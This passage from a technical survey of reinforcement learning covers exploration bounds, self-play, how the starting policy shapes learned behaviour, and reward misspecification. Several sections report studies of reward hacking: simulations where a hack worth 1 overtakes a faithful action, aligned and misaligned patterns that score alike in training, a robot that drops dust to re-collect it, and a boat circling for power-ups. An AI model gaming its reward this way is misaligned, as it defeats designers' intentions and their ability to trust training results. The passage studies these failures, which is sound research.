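They compared several such bounds with the number of steps PPO took in the environments it solved. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a bound ranks the environments by difficulty in exactly the same order as PPO's step counts.

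| Bound | Rank correlation with PPO's steps | Median factor between bound and PPO's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 6.3 million |
| Deliberate exploration (SAT) | 0.26 | 20 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 |

The bound for deliberate exploration is closest in size to PPO's step count but separates easy environments from hard ones poorly, as expected, since PPO doesn't explore that way. The effective horizon predicts PPO's step count about as well as the step count of DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, does (0.77). Laidlaw and colleagues judge the bounds of Dann and colleagues impractical and often too loose to be informative.

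Calculating the effective horizon generally requires the complete table of the environment, and anyone who has that table can find the optimal policy directly. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining why training worked than for predicting whether it will. It also leaves out generalisation, where a network applies what it learned in one state to similar ones. Generalisation may explain some of the 15 cases where PPO solved an environment even though random play ranked the actions wrongly.

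### When the environment is random too

GORP memorises one sequence of actions, which is useless if the same actions can lead to different states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, therefore replace its averages with a neural network that predicts returns from states and actions. The new algorithm, SQIRL, still collects data by random play and looks only a few steps ahead. Its effective horizon is

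H = min over k of [k + log_A(1/Δ_k²)]

where Δ_k is the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best, after k − 1 steps of lookahead on top of the random policy's values. A small gap requires more data, and the formula applies only to values of k for which the greedy choice is optimal.

In a stochastic version of the same 155 environments, each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of these environments, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. PPO solved 96 of the environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL never solved an environment in which both PPO and DQN failed.

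This supports the view that the deep methods succeed for similar reasons, but the comparison favours SQIRL. The experimenters searched for the best lookahead and number of episodes separately for each environment, but tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. SQIRL's guarantee for tables is also generally no better than that of deliberate exploration, because the bound on the samples it needs contains the factor A^H. Its advantage is that it covers many kinds of neural network, for which deliberate exploration has no comparable guarantee.

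Later papers extend the idea. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) proposes a theoretical reason for the finding. It suggests that deep reinforcement learning may approximate a policy that chooses each action according to how likely success is if the original policy is followed afterwards. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) proves that "thought actions", which change only the agent's internal state, can shorten the effective horizon in goal-reaching tasks. These actions let the agent switch to useful behaviour that its policy already contains.

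*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal in one class of tasks. Transitions must be deterministic, each sequence of actions must lead to its own state, and the only reward must be a fixed amount for a correct final result. A language model that solves a mathematics problem token by token fits this description. The greedy policy is optimal because an action has a positive value under random play exactly when some continuation leads to a correct answer, so the policy never leaves the paths that can still succeed.

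The theorem assumes that the values are known, but finding them can be hopeless. If a model chooses each token uniformly at random from 50,000 and only one ten-token answer is correct, it finds that answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. The tree used to prove the worst-case bound is a task of this kind. In practice, language models are pre-trained first, which makes sensible answers far more likely.

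### Playing against oneself

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the environment and affects how much an agent can learn. A random player that faces an expert loses every time, so every action earns the same reward and the player can't learn which actions are better. If the agent wins with probability p, earning 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the variance of its reward is 4p(1 − p). The variance is about 0.004 when the agent wins one game in a thousand and reaches its maximum of 1 when it wins half.

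Self-play keeps p near one half by making the agent play against itself. At first both sides play at random, and one of them usually wins by chance if the game is short or simple enough. The update makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Both sides then use the improved policy, so the opponent improves at the same rate as the agent.

AlphaZero, a program from the late 2010s, learned chess, shogi and Go from only the rules, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Silver, who led that research, has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns from its own experience. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Richard Sutton's new Oak Lab has a similar aim.

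Games with hidden information are harder for self-play because the best move depends on what the opponent expects. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns to beat its current self can go from rock to paper to scissors and back without improving. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. Early in training, the program Ataraxos made large updates but was strongly penalized for moving away from random play, and both the updates and the penalty shrank later. If the penalty shrank too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then lost the variety it needed to keep learning.

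The Stratego program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its training cost a few thousand dollars. The reinforcement learning ran for one week on 16 graphics processors and used 163 million games, about a thirtieth as many as an earlier program that did not reach the level of the best humans. Some of Ataraxos's strength came from a search before each move, which used a separate network to guess the hidden pieces.

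Self-play does not solve the problem of a reward that random play can't reach, because matching the players' strength doesn't help if neither side ever wins. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a game in which two players build armies on a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. The bases are at least 17 steps apart, and two random players rarely capture anything.

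Straka and colleagues therefore began training with the bases only 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in five stages, up to 17 to 28 steps. The agent moved to the next stage once it won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random opponent. It received a reward only for winning or losing, although its self-play games eventually averaged about 730 turns. After a week of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

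In self-play, the agent also practises only in positions that its own play reaches, and people have since beaten strong Go programs by steering them into unfamiliar ones. Straka and colleagues found a way to retain some of what the agent learned against its earlier selves that takes little computation. They averaged the parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training instead of using the latest ones. From round 4,000 onwards, the averaged version was stronger in every comparison, by a mean of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games.

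## How the starting policy shapes the result

Random play can find more than one good way to behave. Suppose the corridor has coins of equal value at each end and the agent starts in the middle cell. Walking straight to either end earns the same return, and no policy earns more. A proof that training reaches an optimal policy does not show which of the two the agent will learn. That depends partly on the policy before training and partly on luck.

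### Two actions with the same reward

Take a single choice in which two actions earn the highest reward, r*, and at least one other action earns less. Under the exact softmax policy gradient, each action's score changes at the rate π(a)[r(a) − J]. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two best actions. The log of their ratio equals the difference between their scores, so it changes at the rate

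p₁(r* − J) − p₂(r* − J) = (p₁ − p₂)(r* − J).

J stays below r* because a softmax policy with finite scores always gives the worse action some probability. The expression therefore has the same sign as p₁ − p₂, so whichever of the two actions starts out more likely increases its lead. The two actions have the same advantage, but the policy takes the likelier one more often and so reinforces it more often.

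This table follows exact updates with a step size of 1 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0.

| Steps | Action 1 (reward 1) | Action 2 (reward 1) | Action 3 (reward 0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |

Between steps 50 and 1,100, the expected reward rises by only about 0.01, while action 2 loses more than two-thirds of its probability. Someone watching only the reward would think training had finished.

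Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that the ratio always grows, but left open how the probability is finally divided. Two conserved quantities determine the final split. For each action, let v be e raised to minus its score. They showed in their proof that v₂ − v₁ never changes for two tied actions. The total of all the scores also stays constant, because the changes π(a)[r(a) − J] add up to zero. Since the scores of the inferior actions fall without limit, the combined score of the tied actions must rise without limit. But if action 1 starts ahead, v₂ can never drop below the fixed gap v₂ − v₁, so the score of action 2 stays bounded. Only the score of action 1 can keep rising, and its probability goes to 1. In the example, this convergence is slow because the ratio grows roughly as the square root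 of the number of steps.

The effect comes from the update rule. Barzdukas and colleagues note that the exact natural gradient raises the scores of tied actions equally, so the ratio of their probabilities stays where it started. An entropy bonus pulls those probabilities together, because the best policy under that objective gives equal probability to actions with equal rewards.

If the two actions start equally likely, the exact gradient keeps them that way, but the balance is unstable. In the earlier example of sampled updates from a uniform policy, a single draw of action 1 made it nearly three times as likely as action 2. The same happens when the two rewards are equal.

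In 2026 researchers at Geodesic, an AI alignment group, simulated ties between the two best actions. Their update compares each sampled action's reward with the average of a group of samples. Runs that all started with even probabilities ended with very different mixtures of the two actions. Larger groups and smaller steps, which bring the sampled updates closer to the exact gradient, reduced this spread.

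### A faithful action worth 0.8 and a hack worth 1

Geodesic also simulated a choice between unequal rewards. One action represents doing a task faithfully, which works 80% of the time and so earns an average reward of 0.8. Another represents hacking, or collecting the reward without doing the task, which always works and earns 1. A third represents failure.

If hacking starts out rare, training follows the same pattern as the earlier example, where the second-best action became dominant first. With starting probabilities of 0.28 for the faithful action, 0.02 for the hack and 0.70 for failure, the faithful action's score at first rises about ten times as fast as the hack's, but the hack eventually becomes dominant.

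With exact gradients in continuous time, training eventually converges to the hack from any starting policy that gives every action some probability. The starting policy affects only how long this takes, but because designers stop training at some point, it can determine which behaviour they end up with. In Geodesic's exact simulations, runs that started with both actions equally likely moved to hacking, while runs in which hacking started out rare learned the faithful action first.

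Some starting policies led to the faithful action under exact updates, but when training used sampling, a few runs from those same policies happened to draw the hack early and learned it instead. A low initial probability of hacking can thus delay reward hacking and make it less likely within a given number of steps, but does not prevent it in this model.

### Motivations that look the same in training

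The same mathematics applies if the policy is a mixture of internal patterns. Geodesic's model has three patterns: an ineffective one that usually fails, an aligned one and a misaligned one. The aligned and misaligned patterns complete the task equally often in training, but only the aligned one keeps doing so in new situations. Training changes only how often the agent uses each pattern.

The aligned and misaligned patterns earn the same reward in training, so the one that starts with the higher probability grows faster. Geodesic ran the model from three starting points that divided the same total probability differently between the two patterns. Success in training rose identically in all three runs, but only the run that started with more probability on the aligned pattern did well outside the training situations.

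Geodesic state that these models do not prove that language models behave this way. The models have one task, three options and a separate score for each option, and other ways of representing the policy might give stronger or weaker effects. The tie in reward is also easily broken. If the misaligned pattern makes occasional mistakes in training, its average reward is slightly lower, and exact updates will eventually favour the aligned pattern from any start, though this may take very long if the difference in reward is small.

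Barzdukas and colleagues built a related mixture in real language models. They first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model, on transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses questions labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The questions under the two labels are identical. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

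Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. Training on B questions instead had the opposite effect. In a version with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the trained label and again fell to zero on the other.

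Bob earns nothing on A questions, so the reward distinguishes the two characters here. It does not cover how Alice treats B questions, but the model learned that behaviour too because the starting policy linked it to her rewarded behaviour on A questions. Behaviours can also be linked by something less obvious than a name. In another version, the model answered A questions when it reasoned in English and B questions when it reasoned in Chinese, and refused otherwise. Training on B questions rewarded only the final answer, yet the model went from reasoning in Chinese on 40% of A questions to 95%, and its accuracy on A questions fell from 55% to 11%.

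One of their experiments comes close to a tie. Each of three characters answers questions labelled up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuses later ones. The 2025 and 2026 characters should therefore do equally well on 2025 questions, but the fine-tuning data contained three times as many transcripts from the 2025 character. After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, the model answered as the 2025 character 81% of the time, more than four times as often as it answered as the 2026 character. This fits the derivation, although Barzdukas and colleagues did not design the experiment to test it. A further round on 2026 questions moved the model to the 2026 character. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, since none of the characters answers them.

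The mixtures are artificial, with explicit labels and characters that mostly state their names. Barzdukas and colleagues relaxed these features one at a time but found it hard to relax them all at once.

### Simple policies before complex ones

A neural network can represent some policies much more easily than others, whereas no action is easier to represent than another when each has its own score. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) therefore predict in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that training moves in stages, from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. Regret is the gap between the best achievable expected return and the policy's expected return.

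Their theory describes an idealised learner that gives a weight to every setting of the network's parameters and revises the weights as it sees more episodes. After n episodes, the total weight of the settings around a given policy is roughly e to the power −F, where

F = nG + λ log n.

G is the policy's regret, estimated from the n episodes, and λ is its complexity. Because n grows faster than log n, a policy with lower regret eventually has more weight, but a simpler policy with higher regret can have more weight before that. If the simpler policy's regret is 0.1 higher and its λ is 100 lower, the switch comes after about 9,100 episodes.

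The complexity λ, which Elliott and colleagues call the local learning coefficient, measures how sensitive a policy's regret is to changes in its parameters. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose regret is within ε of the policy's shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, so a small λ means that many changes to the parameters barely affect the regret.

To test the prediction, Elliott and colleagues used plain REINFORCE to train a network with 15 convolutional layers to steer a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main setting, they put the cheese in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The agent soon learned to go up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it switched fairly suddenly to walking towards the corner, passing through the cheese on the way if possible. Finally it learned to go straight to the cheese.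 Over 25 runs, the average estimates of λ in these three phases were about 28, 126 and 329.

The estimate also drifted down during the last phase, when the policy hardly changed, so it reflects how the network represents a policy as well as what the agent does.

The rising estimates agree with the prediction, but Elliott and colleagues chose this setting because it most often produced both switches. With γ = 0.99 and the cheese in a random cell in 60% or 70% of episodes, no run went through the corner-seeking phase. The theorem also requires that no episode can earn more than the optimal expected return from its starting state, which mostly limits it to environments without randomness. How the idealised learner relates to gradient descent is an open question.

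If two policies have equal regret, the theory predicts that the idealised learner will increasingly favour the one with the smaller λ, whichever it favoured at first. With separate scores and exact updates, by contrast, the policy that starts ahead wins. Both effects could occur in a real network, and neither theory predicts which would be stronger.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

A random seed determines a run's random numbers, which can include the initial weights and the sampled actions. Running the same training with several seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. In the cheese experiment with γ = 0.98 and the cheese in a random cell in 70% of episodes, some runs went through the corner-seeking phase and others skipped it.

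The effect can be larger when much of the action range earns nothing. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies agents that bid in an auction where a range of bids returns zero. If the initial policy bids mostly in that range, REINFORCE has almost nothing to learn from. Shifting the initial bids towards useful values gave mixed results, and some runs still never left zero. Even runs that started with better bids sometimes learned for a while and then collapsed.

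Language models show such variation too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters from scratch, saving copies along the way, and then applied reinforcement learning to these copies using GRPO and school-level mathematics problems. Two runs with different seeds started from a copy that had seen 4 billion tokens of text. Their training rewards were nearly identical, but only one improved greatly on test problems. The other barely improved with one attempt per problem and got worse with 32. Its reward on held-out problems levelled off at 10%, which it received just for putting its answers in the right format.

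This sensitivity had disappeared by 10 billion tokens. For the earlier copies, Bansal and colleagues report the seeds that worked, so those results show what is possible rather than typical.

### Starting from a pre-trained model

Uniform guessing has a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of producing a correct ten-token answer. Pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text, greatly improves these odds. If it raises the probability of each correct token to one half, the model produces the whole answer once in 1,024 attempts on average. At one tenth per token, the chance is 1 in 10 billion, which is far too small for ordinary training to find the answer by sampling.

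Relatively little pre-training can be enough for easy problems. The copy pre-trained on 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of the school-level test problems on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, applying reinforcement learning directly did about as well as the usual procedure, which first trains the model on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning).

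The pre-trained model also affects which weights reinforcement learning changes. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, the sets of weights changed by any two runs overlapped by about 58% on average, compared with roughly 44% expected by chance. The overlap disappeared when they rotated the weights in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged, so it depends on how the starting model stores what it has learned. However, runs that change similar sets of weights don't necessarily produce similar behaviour.

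In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pre-trained small models on several collections of mathematics solutions, each with its own recognisable format, such as computer code or ordinary prose. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. Within one pass through the training questions, a model was usually producing nearly all its solutions in a single format.

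Training sometimes settled on a format other than the most common one. One model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in a more accurate one, and it settled on the second. This is expected, since a format's growth depends on both its probability and its advantage. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the pre-training data in the less accurate format, the model settled on that format, even though the initial mix of answers was similar and the other format was still more accurate. The resulting model performed worse. The initial shares and accuracies of the formats were therefore not enough to predict the result.

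Larger models, with a billion parameters, tended to settle on prose, even in a case where it was the rarest format at the start. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy preserved some of the other formats.

### When every likely answer earns the same reward

A pre-trained model's output distribution may be so concentrated that all its likely answers to a question earn the same low reward. Every advantage is then close to zero. In GRPO, for example, if the model answers correctly 1% of the time and generates eight answers per question, about 92% of the groups contain only wrong answers and contribute nothing to the policy gradient.

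Drawing more answers helps with that sampling problem, but the exact gradient can be tiny too. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for a single question

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6Lcσ^(2/3)

where V is the expected reward, L is the length of the answer in tokens, σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers, and c measures how strongly the token scores respond to the parameters. The bound does not depend on V, so the gradient can vanish when the answers are uniformly bad as well as when they are uniformly good. Rescaling the update for a whole batch doesn't solve this, because questions with varied rewards still dominate the batch.

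Razin and colleagues examined seven text-generation datasets with two older models, GPT-2 and T5. In three of the datasets, many inputs had a low average reward, and the reward hardly varied from answer to answer. Reinforcement learning raised the reward on these inputs less than on others. On a question-answering dataset, the correlation between an input's initial spread of rewards and the size of its later change in reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning.

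Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because it raises the probability of a good answer that the designers supply, whether or not the model would have produced it. A small amount may be enough, since on some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs let later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

Training can be slow even when the starting policy gives the best answer a reasonable probability. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a starting policy that gives a slightly inferior answer twice the probability of the best one. From there, exact policy gradient has to pass through policies that make the best answer exponentially less likely before it reaches a nearly optimal one. This is the slow escape described earlier for small tables.

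### New abilities or better use of old ones

Because a pre-trained model can already do so much, researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. According to Bansal and colleagues, Yang Yue and others argued in 2025 that it mainly makes the model more reliable at what it could already do. The evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In the experiments behind this view, training raises pass@1 but not pass@k for large k.

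Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 27.5%, and its average pass@32 is about 90%. If training makes it always solve the first and never the second, pass@1 rises to 50%, but pass@32 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem even with many attempts.

Zhao and colleagues saw a mild version of this. As one of their models settled on a single format, its pass@1 rose, but its pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training. But choosing a format cannot explain all the improvement, since a model pre-trained on only one kind of solution also got better. Reinforcement learning on school-level problems also improved results on harder problems left out of that training.

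Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when they applied it directly to the pre-trained model. When it followed supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. They suggest that fine-tuning had already taught the model solutions to those questions, so reinforcement learning could do little more than refine them. In their view, sharpening results largely from the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, not from reinforcement learning itself.

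However, a rise in pass@32 does not prove that an ability is new. If the pre-trained model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@32 on that problem is about 3%, but its pass@1,000 is about 63%. Training that makes the solution common would look like expansion when measured at 32 attempts and like sharpening at several thousand. The dispute is therefore partly about how rare a behaviour can be and still count as something the model can do.

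Direct reinforcement learning was also weaker on harder, competition-style problems, where it still did worse than the usual procedure. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model with four times as many parameters performed better at the start but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the original model's pre-training made the gain much larger.

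## When the reward differs from what the designers wanted

Better exploration, more data and a good starting policy all help training reach a higher return under the reward function the designers wrote. If that function is wrong, a convergence theorem still guarantees that training reaches a policy that is optimal under it, so a stronger guarantee makes it more certain that training will produce a policy the designers did not want.

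### A robot that earns 1 for each unit of dust

Russell and Norvig (1995) warn in *Artificial Intelligence* that designers who measure a cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up may get an agent that brings in dirt every morning and quickly removes it. The designers want a clean floor, but cleanliness is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt.

For example, a robot might be in a room that contains 5 units of dust. At each step it can pick up one unit, drop one unit it has collected, or wait. It earns a reward of 1 for every unit it picks up, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Cleaning the room once earns at most 5. Alternately picking up and dropping the same unit forever earns 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50.

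Suppose a reward of 1 for every step that begins with a clean floor would capture what the designers want. That reward function ranks the robot's options very differently from the one used in training.

| Behaviour | Return for dust collected | Return for a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the room, then wait | 4.9 | 95.1 |
| Pick up and drop one unit forever, ignoring the rest | 50.3 | 0 |
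| Clean the room, then drop and pick up one unit forever | 52.2 | 47.8 |

The last row shows the optimal policy for the dust reward. It matches the policy the designers wanted for the first five steps, but after that the floor is clean only half the time. A smaller γ does not help, because in a clean room dropping a unit of dust and picking it up again always earns more than waiting, which earns nothing.

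This room has only six states (0 to 5 units of dust on the floor), so a Q-learning robot can easily meet the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's theorem. The theorem then guarantees that the robot's Q-values will end up higher for dropping dust than for leaving a clean floor alone. A robot that stops exploring early enough might serve the designers better, because it may clean the room and then wait.

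Similar cases have occurred in practice. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat-racing game in which the agent circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. In a simulated running task, better optimisation produced a cartwheel that scored so far above earlier gaits that it broke the simulator.

### When one reward function can stand in for another

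Researchers call the reward function used in training a proxy and the one that captures the designers' wishes the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

An improvement under one is a loss under the other, as with the second and fourth rows of the table.

In the paper's cleaning example, a robot can clean or leave an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is safe. If one set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy, it leads by at least 1, and the kitchen can at most cancel that lead, so the higher-scoring set is never worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together,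 which are worth more to the owner.

The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can randomise. If the robot cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, it earns an average of 0.5 under both reward functions. If it cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, it averages 0.4 under the proxy but 1.4 under the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher under the proxy, even though the second earns more true reward.

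Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every finite environment, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises the expected return under one reward function while lowering it under the other. Expected return is a weighted sum of discounted visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, and the rewards are the weights. If the two returns rise fastest for different changes in the visit counts, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, and a policy that randomises can make arbitrarily small changes.

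Considering only policies that score nearly the best under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction.

For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, a safe and useful proxy exists. The proof starts from the true reward and gradually changes it towards one that reverses some ranking, stopping where two policies first tie. Designers could build a proxy this way only if they already knew the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a weighted sum of visit counts can only rise, fall or stay constant, so a proxy that doesn't score all the policies equally must either match the true reward's ranking completely or reverse it.

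That paper also extends the definition to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Even with a correct reward function, wrong transition probabilities can lead the agent to rank two policies in the wrong order. Such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large policy sets. The conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward on a finite set of policies do not guarantee a safe model.

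Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is a strict standard. It requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, even though training may never move from one to the other. They cite a study of nine hand-built proxies, five of which led to reward hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which reward hacking occurs if optimising a correlated proxy leads to a lower true return than that of a base policy, such as typical human driving. The dust-dropping robot, with a true return of 47.8, is then hacking if the base policy earns 60 but not if it earns 20. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves, under its assumptions, that the optimal policy for its repaired proxy does at least as well as the reference policy.

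### Why the true return rises and then falls

Training on a flawed proxy often improves the true return at first. Suppose a robot has two hours to divide between wiping rooms, which takes one hour each, and thoroughly cleaning them, which takes two. The proxy reward is 1 for each room wiped or thoroughly cleaned, but the designers value only thorough cleaning. At first the robot does almost nothing. Training increases both activities equally, because that raises the proxy return fastest, until the robot wipes two-thirds of a room and thoroughly cleans two-thirds of another, which uses up its two hours. It can then raise the proxy return only by doing less thorough cleaning, since each room it no longer thoroughly cleans leaves time to wipe two. It ends up wiping two rooms and thoroughly cleaning none. The proxy return has risen from 0 to 1.33 to 2, while the true return has gone from 0 to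 0.67 and back to 0.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give this explanation in general form in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. (Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and an idealised optimiser moves through it in a straight line until it hits a face. If the angle between the two reward functions is below 90 degrees, the true return rises along this line. At the face the path has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true return. This risk grows the more the path turns, so further optimisation becomes riskier as training goes on.

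Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true return. They generated small environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables, and built proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random one. They then computed the best policy for the proxy at many strengths of optimisation. The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. This figure is a poor guide to how often real proxies fail, because it depends on how they drew the rewards, and designers' mistakes are not random.

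The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designers know that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. They should stop at the first step where

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin(θ) ‖R₁‖,

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, after removing any part that cannot affect the ranking of policies. In the example with two activities, θ is 45 degrees and the right-hand side is 1. The gain per unit of distance is 1.41 on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so the rule stops the robot at the turn, where the true return is highest.

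The rule can stop training too early because it has to prevent a drop for every true reward within the angle θ. If the designers had wanted only wiping, the angle would also be 45 degrees, but stopping at the turn would give them 0.67 instead of the 2 they would get by continuing. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. The guarantee doesn't hold if the designers underestimate the angle.

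### Rewards that come from a model

Designers who cannot write down a reward function can train one on examples or human judgements. A learned reward function can be accurate on its training data and still produce a bad policy, because training the policy changes which situations occur. For example, a learned reward for the cleaning robot might be correct except that it wrongly gives a reward of 1 for picking up dust the robot dropped itself. If this happens in one in 10,000 training examples, the average error on the training data is 0.0001. But a policy optimised for this reward would spend half its time picking up dust it had dropped, so the learned reward's average error on that policy's behaviour would be about 0.5.

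In 2024 Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this. A low enough average error in the learned reward function guarantees a good policy, but how low it must be depends on the data distribution. For any fixed average error above zero, some data distributions allow a learned reward function with no more than that error to produce a very poor policy. More data and larger reward models seem to help in practice. Karwowski and colleagues report that both made the later fall in true reward less steep in a study of language models by Leo Gao and others.

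A language model's own outputs can also supply the reward, so training doesn't require known correct answers. Some methods reward the answer that most of the model's samples agree on, and others reward confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that all such methods amplify the model's initial preferences. Training makes the model's favourite answer to a question more common, whether it is right or wrong. Performance rose and then collapsed with every method they tried, although training on small datasets avoided the collapse. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model and much less on engineering choices.

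### Changes that leave the optimum alone

Some changes to a reward function are safe in every environment, but others change which policy is optimal. Designers often add rewards for progress (reward shaping) because random play may take too long to reach the real reward. In a ten-cell corridor with a coin at the right end, an obvious choice is a bonus of 0.1 for every move to the right. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, walking straight to the coin then earns about 1.8, but stepping back and forth between two cells earns about 5, so the optimal policy under the new reward never takes the coin.

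Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known failures of shaping to bonuses of this kind. Their remedy is to choose a potential Φ, a number for each state, and to add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode, the discounted bonuses are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Every potential except the first appears twice with opposite signs, so the total is −Φ(s₀), provided that the potential is 0 where the episode ends. If Φ is −0.1 times the distance to the coin, each policy that starts in cell 1 gains exactly 0.9, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

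Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designers know more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this work by describing all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

The dust reward fails because it rewards picking dust up but doesn't penalize dropping it. If Φ is minus the amount of dust on the floor, the bonus for dropping a unit in a clean room is −0.99, and the bonus for picking it up one step later is 1, or 0.99 after discounting, so the loop adds nothing overall. But the bonus adds the same total of 5 whether the robot cleans or waits, so it can't replace a reward for a clean floor and can only help the robot learn from one.

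Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on a Q-learner as adding the potential function Φ to its initial Q-table. This fits the earlier result that, with discounting, the initial table affects how long Q-learning takes to converge but not the values it converges to.

### Errors that do no harm

The results on hackability and shaping concern how reward functions rank policies, but whether a wrong ranking matters in practice also depends on which policies training passes through. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for policy gradient and classifies errors in the proxy reward by their effect on the true reward. Its theory covers a softmax policy that answers a single question, trained with exact gradients and very small steps.

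| Error in the proxy | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | None | Can lead to reward hacking |
| A bad answer gets a middling score | It starts out more likely than the best answer | Can stall training near the bad answer |
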